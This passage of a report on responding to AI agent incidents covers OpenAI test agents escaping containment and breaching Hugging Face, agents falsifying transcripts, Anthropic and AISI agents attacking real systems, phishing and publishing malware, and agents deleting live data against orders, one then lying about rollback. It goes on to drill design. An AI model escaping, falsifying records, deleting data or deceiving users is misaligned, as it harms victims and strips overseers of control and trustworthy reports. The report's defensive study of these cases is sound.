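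Under US practice 7, an organisation verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume. OpenAI did strengthen it, but the agents then used previously unknown flaws, which a check of the known routes would have missed. A trial run would have been more likely to reveal them, since the agents escaped so quickly. OpenAI could have given a limited number of agents the unsolved tasks for a day or two, with an alarm on any outside connection. This might not have worked, because agents in the real incident built on one another's discoveries and a small group might have found less. But the full experiments, which Wijk and colleagues put at tens of thousands of agents, gave them many more chances to find a way out.

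The later events also show why eradication has to cover more than running agents. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different model found key material and code for forging passes in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again, without needing any earlier agent to still be running.

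Because the theft came after the rebuild, the leftovers probably did too, so they don't show that the cleaning on 5 and 6 July was careless. Nobody knew about the theft, so OpenAI had no reason to replace the key, which remained useful for six days.

### How Hugging Face noticed and rebuilt

Hugging Face found the intrusion about six days before OpenAI's second round of response began. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections between them. The company cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, after the attack had run through the weekend.

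Hugging Face's alerts had a problem similar to OpenAI's. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security systems produced signals, but the alerts did not reach the right severity level. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that defences had blocked many intrusion attempts over several days without anyone following them up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Kaspersky recommends drills that measure how fast key staff respond at night and on weekends, which would show whether that change works.

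The 58 hours only partly measure Hugging Face's speed. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, but they don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell well before the company cut access. If those runs had continued, the damage could have been worse even with the same response time.

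Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered test code that staff could not distinguish from real hidden malware, so replacing each machine was more reliable than inspecting it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, says the measures that worked included mass replacement of credentials and the use of infrastructure that staff replace instead of repairing.

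Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions to find out what had happened. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's explanation of its method. While fighting the intrusion, staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents were using as a base. They matched those logs against Hugging Face's own records, using AI to decode hidden data and put events in order. Hugging Face says the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days.

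The investigation nearly stalled at the start because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked requests that included logs containing real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should therefore test it on realistic attack logs beforehand.

The decoding affected recovery as well as the written history. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff could identify once they had reproduced the agents' encryption key. An investigator who stopped after the simple search would have left most of the secrets off the list to be replaced.

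### How the two companies made the connection

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous group of agents but did not identify the model behind it. The next day, while OpenAI's own agents were still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation, so each company had evidence that the other needed.

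With hindsight, OpenAI could have searched its network records for Hugging Face's name on 16 or 17 July. It was running a large number of hacking agents, and a public report had just described an attack by hacking agents. A search then might have prevented the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. When a victim reports an attack that an operator's agents could have carried out, the operator should check whether they did, since checking would take little effort for other operators too.

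OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, one day after finding the link. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the events of July and said the models had tried to get test solutions. This account was necessarily incomplete. Wijk and colleagues later judged that understanding the scorer was the stronger motive, and OpenAI's August report added the warning signs from May and June. Quick disclosure was still useful because other services had to check whether agents had used their users' accounts.

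### From the first stop to the last checkpoint

OpenAI responded more broadly the second time. During the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. At 00:55 they deleted the account that an agent had made the previous afternoon, eight hours earlier. Later they removed Artifactory from the agents' environment entirely, whereas two weeks earlier they had repaired it and put it back. They also began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

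OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the research model's family had ended, but OpenAI gives 25 July as the date it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and the next day staff found the remaining checkpoint.

That checkpoint came from the same family and may have been a different version, so the public statement was not necessarily wrong. The checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. A company that runs agents could miss copies in the same way if several departments had set them up under different names. Its inventory should list every copy, and after an order to stop, someone has to check that each one has stopped.

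### When agents falsify the record

Responders usually rely on the log of an agent's actions because the agent's own report may be wrong. In this incident, some agents falsified the log.

Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. Agents had falsified results in at least 96 of them, roughly 7%. They had replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the machine carried out another. In one trial, an agent issued a command that should have printed REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST.

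All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests. The agents tried to fool the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to mislead human investigators. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the researchers expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts. One possible explanation is that the agents changed the results before the system recorded them, without altering the log itself. The log would then be an accurate record of a false result and could still mislead someone reading it.

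A responder should therefore compare an agent's log with a record from a system the agent does not control. Hugging Face did this when it matched the agents' logs to its own. For the invented shop, the responder could use the database's log, as long as the agent cannot alter the database server. If the agent's log contains an address change but the database's log contains a deletion, the responder should rely on the database's log.

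Some records were also lost, because some of the computing environments reset during the test and wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. OpenAI copied that board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the underlying system. The researchers found no successful deletion in their transcripts, but the transcripts did not cover that day, and they could not rule one out. A copy made on 27 June, or regular copies after that, would have given investigators something to compare with the 20 July copy.

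The researchers had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Its analysis contained errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it played down plainly deceptive behaviour. Investigators of a large incident may have to use AI, but they should check a sample by hand and, where possible, use a different model from the one under investigation.

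### What OpenAI changed, and what it promised

OpenAI's most important change makes pausing the default response to a serious alert. Monitors now check agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 27 June the question was whether the evidence justified stopping. Under the new rule, staff would instead have had to show that nothing was wrong, which they could not have done because they had themselves confirmed the unauthorised message board. On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Both examples assume that the alert would have counted as severe, though neither alert was obviously dramatic when it arrived. The rule's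 effect therefore depends heavily on the severity scale, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

Thirty minutes would be too long for many deployed agents. OpenAI also aims for the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. The two periods add up to an hour, in which the shop's scheduled job would have removed 120 accounts at two deletions a minute. An agent that fast needs an automatic limit like the one suggested for the shop's key.

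OpenAI uses the heading "Changes made" for finished work and for plans, so the wording of each item matters. As of 26 August, the position was roughly this:

| Part of the response | In place | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A requirement to monitor reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
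| Pausing | Round-the-clock pages, the 30-minute rule and the option for paged staff to end an experiment | Automatic termination if nobody answers a page, and eventually automatic shutdown for severe problems |
| Shutdown tools | A complete block on ExploitGym | A tool to find and halt tests across the company by task, agent or type of work |
| Decision rights | An existing incident response plan | A protocol that settles who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart |
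| Restarting | Separate approval for each workload, with limits on its network and environment | Upgrades for the workloads that could not yet resume |

The missing shutdown tool would have helped in July, when staff spent ten days finding every part of the model family. Clear decision rights would also have helped. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June, and OpenAI does not identify anyone who had to approve that advice or the restart on 7 July.

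Approving workloads one at a time is clearly better than resuming the cyber evaluations together. OpenAI wrote in August that some research was slowly restarting under the new controls and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The published conditions cover safeguards such as network limits and monitoring, but they fall short of a recovery condition because they do not require a demonstration that staff can stop the workload and repair what it damages.

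### Testing the claim about earlier detection

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means before about 04:38 on 10 July. The agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials they later shared until 09:41 that morning, so a prompt pause would probably have prevented the breach. The agents could still have been on the internet for about two days by then.

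The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent that found the message board called the activity there "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to take part. But OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its review specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour it had found in this incident. If the deployed monitor shares those improvements, its success on the same events is weak evidence that it would catch future incidents.

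A fairer replay would lock the monitor's settings first, then feed it every transcript from May to July in chronological order, including those from agents that behaved well. OpenAI could then publish when the monitor would first have correctly paged staff and how many false alarms would have come before that. A monitor that paged staff fifty times a day might have flagged the agents on 8 July, but staff would probably have stopped paying attention to it.

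Because the replay would use only old events, an outside team should also plant new problems that the monitor's developers have not seen, such as a different hidden channel or a transcript with falsified results. Some of the planted agents should avoid mentioning their plans in their reasoning. The agents in July made little effort to hide theirs, and a monitor that relies on stated plans could fail if a later model does not state them.

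None of this would test the decision that failed on 27 June. To test it, OpenAI would have to page its on-call staff without warning, preferably early on a Sunday, with evidence as ambiguous as the scan was. The exercise should end when every copy of the agent has stopped, and the organisers should record how long that took and who made the decision.

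## Other incidents with agents in use and under test

Organisations that run agents are more likely to lose data to a single agent doing routine work than to have hundreds of their agents attack another company. Public accounts of three such losses between July 2025 and April 2026 are detailed enough to follow the response. Tests at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) add evidence on how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed.

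### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated the order to the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still delete everything because Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

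Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted it had run commands without permission. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr says when the deletion happened or how long Lemkin took to discover it. The deletion was complete by the time he did, so he could only try to recover the data.

The agent made that harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces a post from 18 July in which Lemkin says the rollback worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer may have been a guess. If Lemkin had tried a rollback during the first nine days, he would have known not to believe the agent.

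Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune says Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit did. Lemkin may have lost work done after the saved point, but how much is unknown.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started that weekend to separate development and live databases. The agent now works on the development database by default and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything, although SaaStr doubts that this would enforce a freeze.

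### An OpenClaw agent in a personal inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox, where it deleted more than 200 emails.

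Yue saw the deletions as they happened and repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the process there. Nobody has published how long this took. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes hundreds of deleted emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

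It is also unknown whether Yue recovered the emails. She probably could have if the agent had only moved them to the trash, because many services keep deleted messages for about 30 days.

Yue thinks the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room for new material, and she thinks it dropped her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a guide for responders, points out that it is her own reconstruction. Ending the process may have destroyed the best evidence of what the agent still had in memory.

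In the guide, killing the process is a last resort, after revoking the agent's access at the service it is using, disconnecting the network and freezing the process. Yue might have been able to revoke the agent's access to her email from her phone if she had known where to find the setting.

Yue had also widened the agent's permissions because it had behaved well. The weeks on the test inbox were decent evidence that it followed instructions when there was little email to process, but not that she could stop it. She could have tested that in a minute, but the test would have been fair only if she sent the stop command during a long run of deletions, since an idle agent has nothing to interrupt.

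### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a key, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume,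 so the command deleted them too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but even an immediate response couldn't have stopped the deletion.

Recovery took much longer. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

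PocketOS relied on an old backup until its newer data came back two days later. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The rental firms still lost most of a Saturday to emergency work, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the old copy in the meantime.

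Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to those commands. The same mistake can now be undone however the agent behaves, provided somebody notices within 48 hours, which may not happen over a weekend. It is unknown whether PocketOS changed its own agent's permissions.

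Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. AI Investigations advises responders not to ask an agent for its reasons in the first hours, because a fluent answer can influence how they remember events. The Replit agent's false answer about rollback is a good reason to follow that advice.

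In all three cases, the limit that mattered was a written instruction. Lemkin used capital letters, Yue told the agent to wait, and PocketOS's rules forbade destructive commands. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how quickly an instruction can lose its effect, even when the agent still has it in memory. Researchers replayed parts of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, this time adding a reminder of the task's limits. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

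### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

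The models had permission to attack fictional companies inside a closed test. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked.

The review began on Thursday 23 July. Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday they had identified all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months before the review found it.

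Anthropic told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Stopping the tests had ended the danger from these agents, but the victims still had the weak passwords and unprotected entry points that had let the agents in. They could have used the weekend between discovery and notification to start fixing these weaknesses.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found more tests with internet access, including a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

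Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened during the attacks, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but in replays it usually carried on, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI did not know about the test, but its automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing a second piece of malicious software when its session timed out and ended the run.

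Less is known about how the damage was repaired. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In its first report, Anthropic mentioned access to several hundred rows of data but not the deletion. It is unknown whether the company recovered the deleted records.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and had resumed them under new rules by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Before testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards, outside partners should now verify that the network is closed, have the model try to break out under close supervision and confirm that the task can be solved. These are sensible conditions for a restart, and the supervised escape attempt resembles the trial run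 that OpenAI could have used on 7 July. But like OpenAI's conditions, they do not cover recovery, since no partner has to practise finding and warning a victim.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions live caught them reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because, based on that reasoning, it treated the whole environment as simulated. An operator that relied on that monitor would not have been alerted to the attack, despite having a complete record of it.

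### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

AISI, the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had its own incident in the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from several models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent posed as several people to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

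On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut internal access to the most capable models before they knew how far the problem extended. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its test on 19 July, though it was dealing with a much larger system.

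The agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so detection was slow even though the agents were stopped quickly once it was found. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the worst run, which covers 34.5 hours. During that run, a user of GitHub, the site that hosted the project, publicly warned that the code contained malware. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent then rewrote the code's history and posted more fake endorsements.

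That user had detected the incident but couldn't have known that AISI was running the agent. A reporting channel like the one in the US guidance doesn't help someone who can't tell which organisation to contact. An agent that uses invented people to conceal its role won't identify its operator, so the operator has to do its own monitoring for harm.

Much of the clean-up was on GitHub, outside AISI's control, so AISI worked with the company to remove what the agents had left and to notify the people they had contacted. The removal mattered for eradication as well as courtesy, because one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and followed them.

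AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious user tried it in an isolated environment, but the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs and began scanning about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

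### The cases side by side

For the tests, the fourth column describes how the agents' runs ended, since Anthropic's staff found the incidents only afterwards.

| Case | Who noticed | Time to stop | Means of stopping | Share of harm reversed | Permissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user; delay unknown | Unknown | None known; the deletion had finished | Database recovered; loss of later changes unknown | Development database by default, with read-only access to live data |
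| OpenClaw | The owner, as it happened | Unknown | Ending the process at the machine, after stop commands failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS | The founder, within ten minutes | Nine seconds for the deletion | None; the deletion had finished | Apparently all the data, after two days; the disruption was permanent | Agent's own: unknown. The host made deletions reversible for 48 hours |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | Unknown; runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours | One time-out and one model that stopped itself; otherwise unknown | Unknown | No internet access by default, and live blocking |
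| AISI's test | AISI's security monitoring; a GitHub user also warned of malware | Up to about three days, including an hour or less after the alert | Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines | Accounts and code removed from GitHub; no lasting harm found | Internet access only with a justification |

The harm in the two database deletions was done almost as soon as it began, so time to stop is a poor measure of either incident, and practising a shutdown wouldn't have helped Lemkin or Crane. Practising a restore would have shown Lemkin that rollback worked and given Crane a chance to discover that his recent backups were on the same volume as the data.

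In the tests, by contrast, the agents worked for many hours, so a quick stop could have prevented much of the harm, but nobody was watching closely enough to order one. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies a lack of live monitoring as common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents.

### What these accounts leave out

A company that suspends an agent after two minutes and restores last night's data has little reason to tell anyone. Published cases therefore probably make responses look worse than they usually are, and they can't show how often agents cause harm or how long a typical organisation takes to stop a harmful agent.

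Other incidents go unreported because nobody knows about them. Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. A deployed agent that altered a few hundred records could also go unnoticed, especially at a company that doesn't keep its logs for long.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with something at stake. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and he puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab stresses that Railway had built protections that the agent bypassed by using an older route. The two accounts are compatible on the main facts but lead to different views of who should have prevented the deletion. There is little evidence for the OpenClaw case beyond Yue's own posts and screenshots.

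First accounts can be wrong even when the people involved are trying to be open. Crane's first account described the loss of months of data, which Railway recovered soon afterwards. Anthropic initially thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later said that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. Both Anthropic and AISI have asked METR for an outside review, which should help, though METR will still depend on them for access.

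The people in the deployed cases were also unusually good at getting attention. Replit's chief executive replied publicly to Lemkin's posts, and Railway's replied to Crane within hours of his data loss. It is unclear whether the publicity made either company work faster. A small business with no audience might have waited longer to get its database back, and its case would be less likely to appear in a table like this one.

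## How response drills are designed and scored

An organisation that stages a practice incident can measure what its staff missed, because it scripted when the harm began and how far it spread. In a real incident, nobody may know either. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, but only in a single line. Older manuals explain how to run such exercises. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers computer emergencies, and *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from the US emergency management agency FEMA, covers disasters of all kinds. Both predate today's AI agents, but most of their advice still applies.

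### Five kinds of drill

Terminology differs between manuals. FEMA lists seven types of exercise and uses "drill" only for the type that practises a single function. Grance and colleagues use "test" for work on the systems themselves and "exercise" for simulations. In ordinary speech, a drill can be any of these. The five kinds below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic.

In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and talk through what they would do, usually for two to eight hours. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a tabletop about an agent called Harbor, which answers support tickets for a company that sells booking software to hotels. Overnight, Harbor has made 214 changes to the records of 19 customers who hadn't asked for any. The facilitator asks whether the team would stop Harbor, what would break for customers if it did, and who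 would decide that that disruption is acceptable.

Questions like these can reveal that a plan names no deputy, or that two managers each think the other is in charge, but not whether a key can be revoked or how long that takes. *EP 1110-2-13*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet on emergency planning, describes tabletops as low in stress, with little attention to real time. An engineer can say "I'd revoke the key" in three seconds, but revoking it took 28 minutes at the invented online shop.

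In a walk-through, responders go through the written plan at their own desks and check each step without carrying it out. They check whether the command in the plan exists, whether the engineer's account is allowed to run it and whether the manager's phone number still works. This is worth an hour because plans go out of date quickly. But a walk-through doesn't test how responders perform under pressure, or whether a command that looks right on the page has any effect.

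In a functional drill, responders carry out the steps on a copy of the system, in real time or close to it. They have to find the right log, block the agent and restore the data. The main weakness of this kind of drill is that the copy may be incomplete. The shop's inventory didn't record that the label-printing program used the agent's key, so a copy built from that inventory would have left the program out. The engineer would have revoked the key in seconds, and the shop wouldn't have learned that doing so also stops it from printing labels for its parcels.

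A live drill uses the systems that customers depend on. Grance and colleagues prefer to test on real systems where feasible, but suggest a stand-in if the organisation isn't confident that the test will succeed. They also suggest combining tests with ordinary work. If someone has to restore a backup anyway, a colleague can time it.

Software companies have taken live testing further with chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures on purpose. Netflix built a program that switched off the company's live servers at random during working hours, when engineers were around to deal with the results. Engineers predict the result of each test beforehand, begin with a small part of the system and stop if customers start to suffer. The shop could interrupt its live agent in the middle of a long task on a quiet morning. It could also add a few dozen invented customers to the live database and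 damage their accounts, since it shouldn't let an agent damage real ones.

An unannounced drill can run on the live system or a copy of it. It is the best test of whether anyone answers an alert at five on a Sunday morning. Grance and colleagues tell organisers to invite participants as early as possible, so an unannounced drill departs from their method and needs extra care. A few people should know about it in advance, including one who can end it at once. Responders also need a way to check whether an alert is real before they contact anyone outside the company. Otherwise they might report a simulated breach to the police or, worse, dismiss a real one as practice. Unannounced drills are tiring, so they suit short tests of noticing and stopping an incident better than a day of restoring data.

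The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers schedules a tabletop exercise every year and a functional exercise every four years. That is too slow for an agent, which may get a new model, new tools and new permissions within months. Grance and colleagues also call for exercises after changes to the organisation or the plan, and for agents those changes are a better trigger than a fixed schedule. They advise training staff and holding a tabletop before the first functional exercise, since people who don't know their roles will spend an expensive exercise learning them.

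### Designing a drill

The organisers first choose a decision that could go wrong. FEMA says each objective should be specific, measurable and tied to a time. In its example, city staff send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. The shop's objective might be for the duty engineer to revoke the agent's key within ten minutes of recognising a problem, while the operations manager is out of reach. Observers could not time an objective such as "improve readiness for AI incidents".

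Next they write the scenario that players will see and the true story behind it. The scenario should be short, because Grance and colleagues warn that players spend their time picking apart a long one. The true story records what the agent did minute by minute and everything it left behind. FEMA calls this record the "ground truth" and appoints someone to keep its details consistent during play. FEMA distributes it to all participants, but the shop should keep it from the players when the drill requires them to work out what an agent did.

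In a good drill, the true story differs from the first explanation. In the Harbor exercise, the team initially suspects that a customer's wording misled the agent. Then an engineer blames a model update from the night before, and a colleague starts drafting a note to customers about it. An hour in, a second log shows that someone used Harbor's key from an unfamiliar address almost 90 minutes before the customer wrote. A team that had already sent the note would have to retract it. To keep this fair, Synergetic Solutions allows reports within the story to be wrong but never lets the narrator mislead the players, so false information should come from a character or from the agent.

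The organisers then schedule the injects, the new information that players receive during the drill. For each inject, they record the time, sender, recipient, channel and exact words. In one sample from Grance and colleagues, players learn that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. FEMA also records the expected response to each inject, and keeps spare injects to prompt players who miss an important step. These prompts stop a drill from stalling, but an observer should still mark the step as missed.

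A fixed schedule causes trouble when players can change what the agent does. If an engineer revokes the agent's key in the fifth minute, the deletions planned for the tenth must not happen. The simplest solution is a script that attempts the deletions on a copy of the system, using a working key that the engineer can revoke. Once she revokes it, the deletions fail without the organisers having to intervene.

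Grance and colleagues divide the staff of a functional exercise into a director, controllers who deliver the injects, data collectors who watch and take notes, and simulators who play outsiders such as customers. A small company can give one person several of these jobs. FEMA allows planners to play when resources are short, provided they don't reveal the scenario. That is difficult for someone who knows where the scheduled job is, so whoever wrote the true story should not join the responding team.

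The drill must not cause a real incident. Under the manuals, someone is in charge of safety, and the drill ends immediately if a real emergency occurs. An agent drill also needs technical limits. The agent's keys should give access only to the copy, and its messages and payments should not reach real recipients. The organisers also need a way to stop everything without relying on the stop mechanism under test. Someone has to test these limits beforehand, since Anthropic and its test builder both mistakenly believed that their agents had no internet access.

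NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to attack an organisation's controls only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. A script that imitates a misbehaving agent is safer than a real agent and does the same damage each time. But it does only what the organisers planned, so it tests the responders better than it tests the barriers around the agent.

After the drill, the players discuss it while their memories are fresh, and the observers compare notes separately. The observers then look for causes the shop can fix, such as "the plan names no deputy", rather than stopping at "the engineer was slow". FEMA wants organisations to give every fix an owner and a deadline, and to track it until it is complete. Its example of a good fix is a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what. People can attend a seminar and remain confused, so the shop should close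 a fix only after testing it in a second drill with the details changed.

### Injects that suit agents

Five injects draw on ways in which agents differ from ordinary software or human intruders.

| Inject | How organisers stage it | What a good response includes |
|---|---|---|
| A false account from the agent | The agent reports one corrected address, while the database log contains dozens of changes | Checking a log the agent can't alter before telling anyone what happened |
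| A stop command that does nothing | The button reports success and the changes continue | Watching until the activity ends, and switching to another method |
| A forgotten scheduled job | A job the agent created keeps running after the agent is offline | Finding whatever is still active, then looking for more |
| A second agent that picks up the work | Another agent treats the damaged records as correct and acts on them | Tracing everything that used the records and stopping that agent too |
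| Missing logs | Organisers remove ten minutes from one log | Recording the gap and looking for another source, without assuming that nothing happened |

*The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), from the same consultancy, Synergetic Solutions, offers useful variations. Unidentified automated visitors flood the websites that a small agency runs for its clients. An engineer blocks them, and their traffic drops for eleven minutes, then returns in a new disguise. A drill should therefore continue for a while after the players think they have succeeded. Later in the scenario, a volunteer finds dozens of notes that read like a shared to-do list, including what to try next if a request fails. The team has to decide whether to delete the notes, hide them or keep them as evidence.

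The scenario uses the missing log particularly well. One client's director demands a yes or no on whether members' home addresses have leaked. The agency's log records two successful requests to the page that holds the addresses, but not what the page returned. The team has to tell the worried director that it doesn't know.

Too many injects overwhelm people, so a first drill might use two of the five. The shop uses all five in the example below because its staff have already been through a real incident.

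### A functional drill at the shop

Three months after its incident, the shop runs a drill on a copy of its systems with invented customers. The staff know the date of the drill but not what will happen in it. From 10:00, a script standing in for the agent replaces one customer's delivery address a minute with somebody else's. At 10:06 it creates a scheduled job that uses the same key to change another address every minute. A second agent books couriers using whatever addresses it finds.

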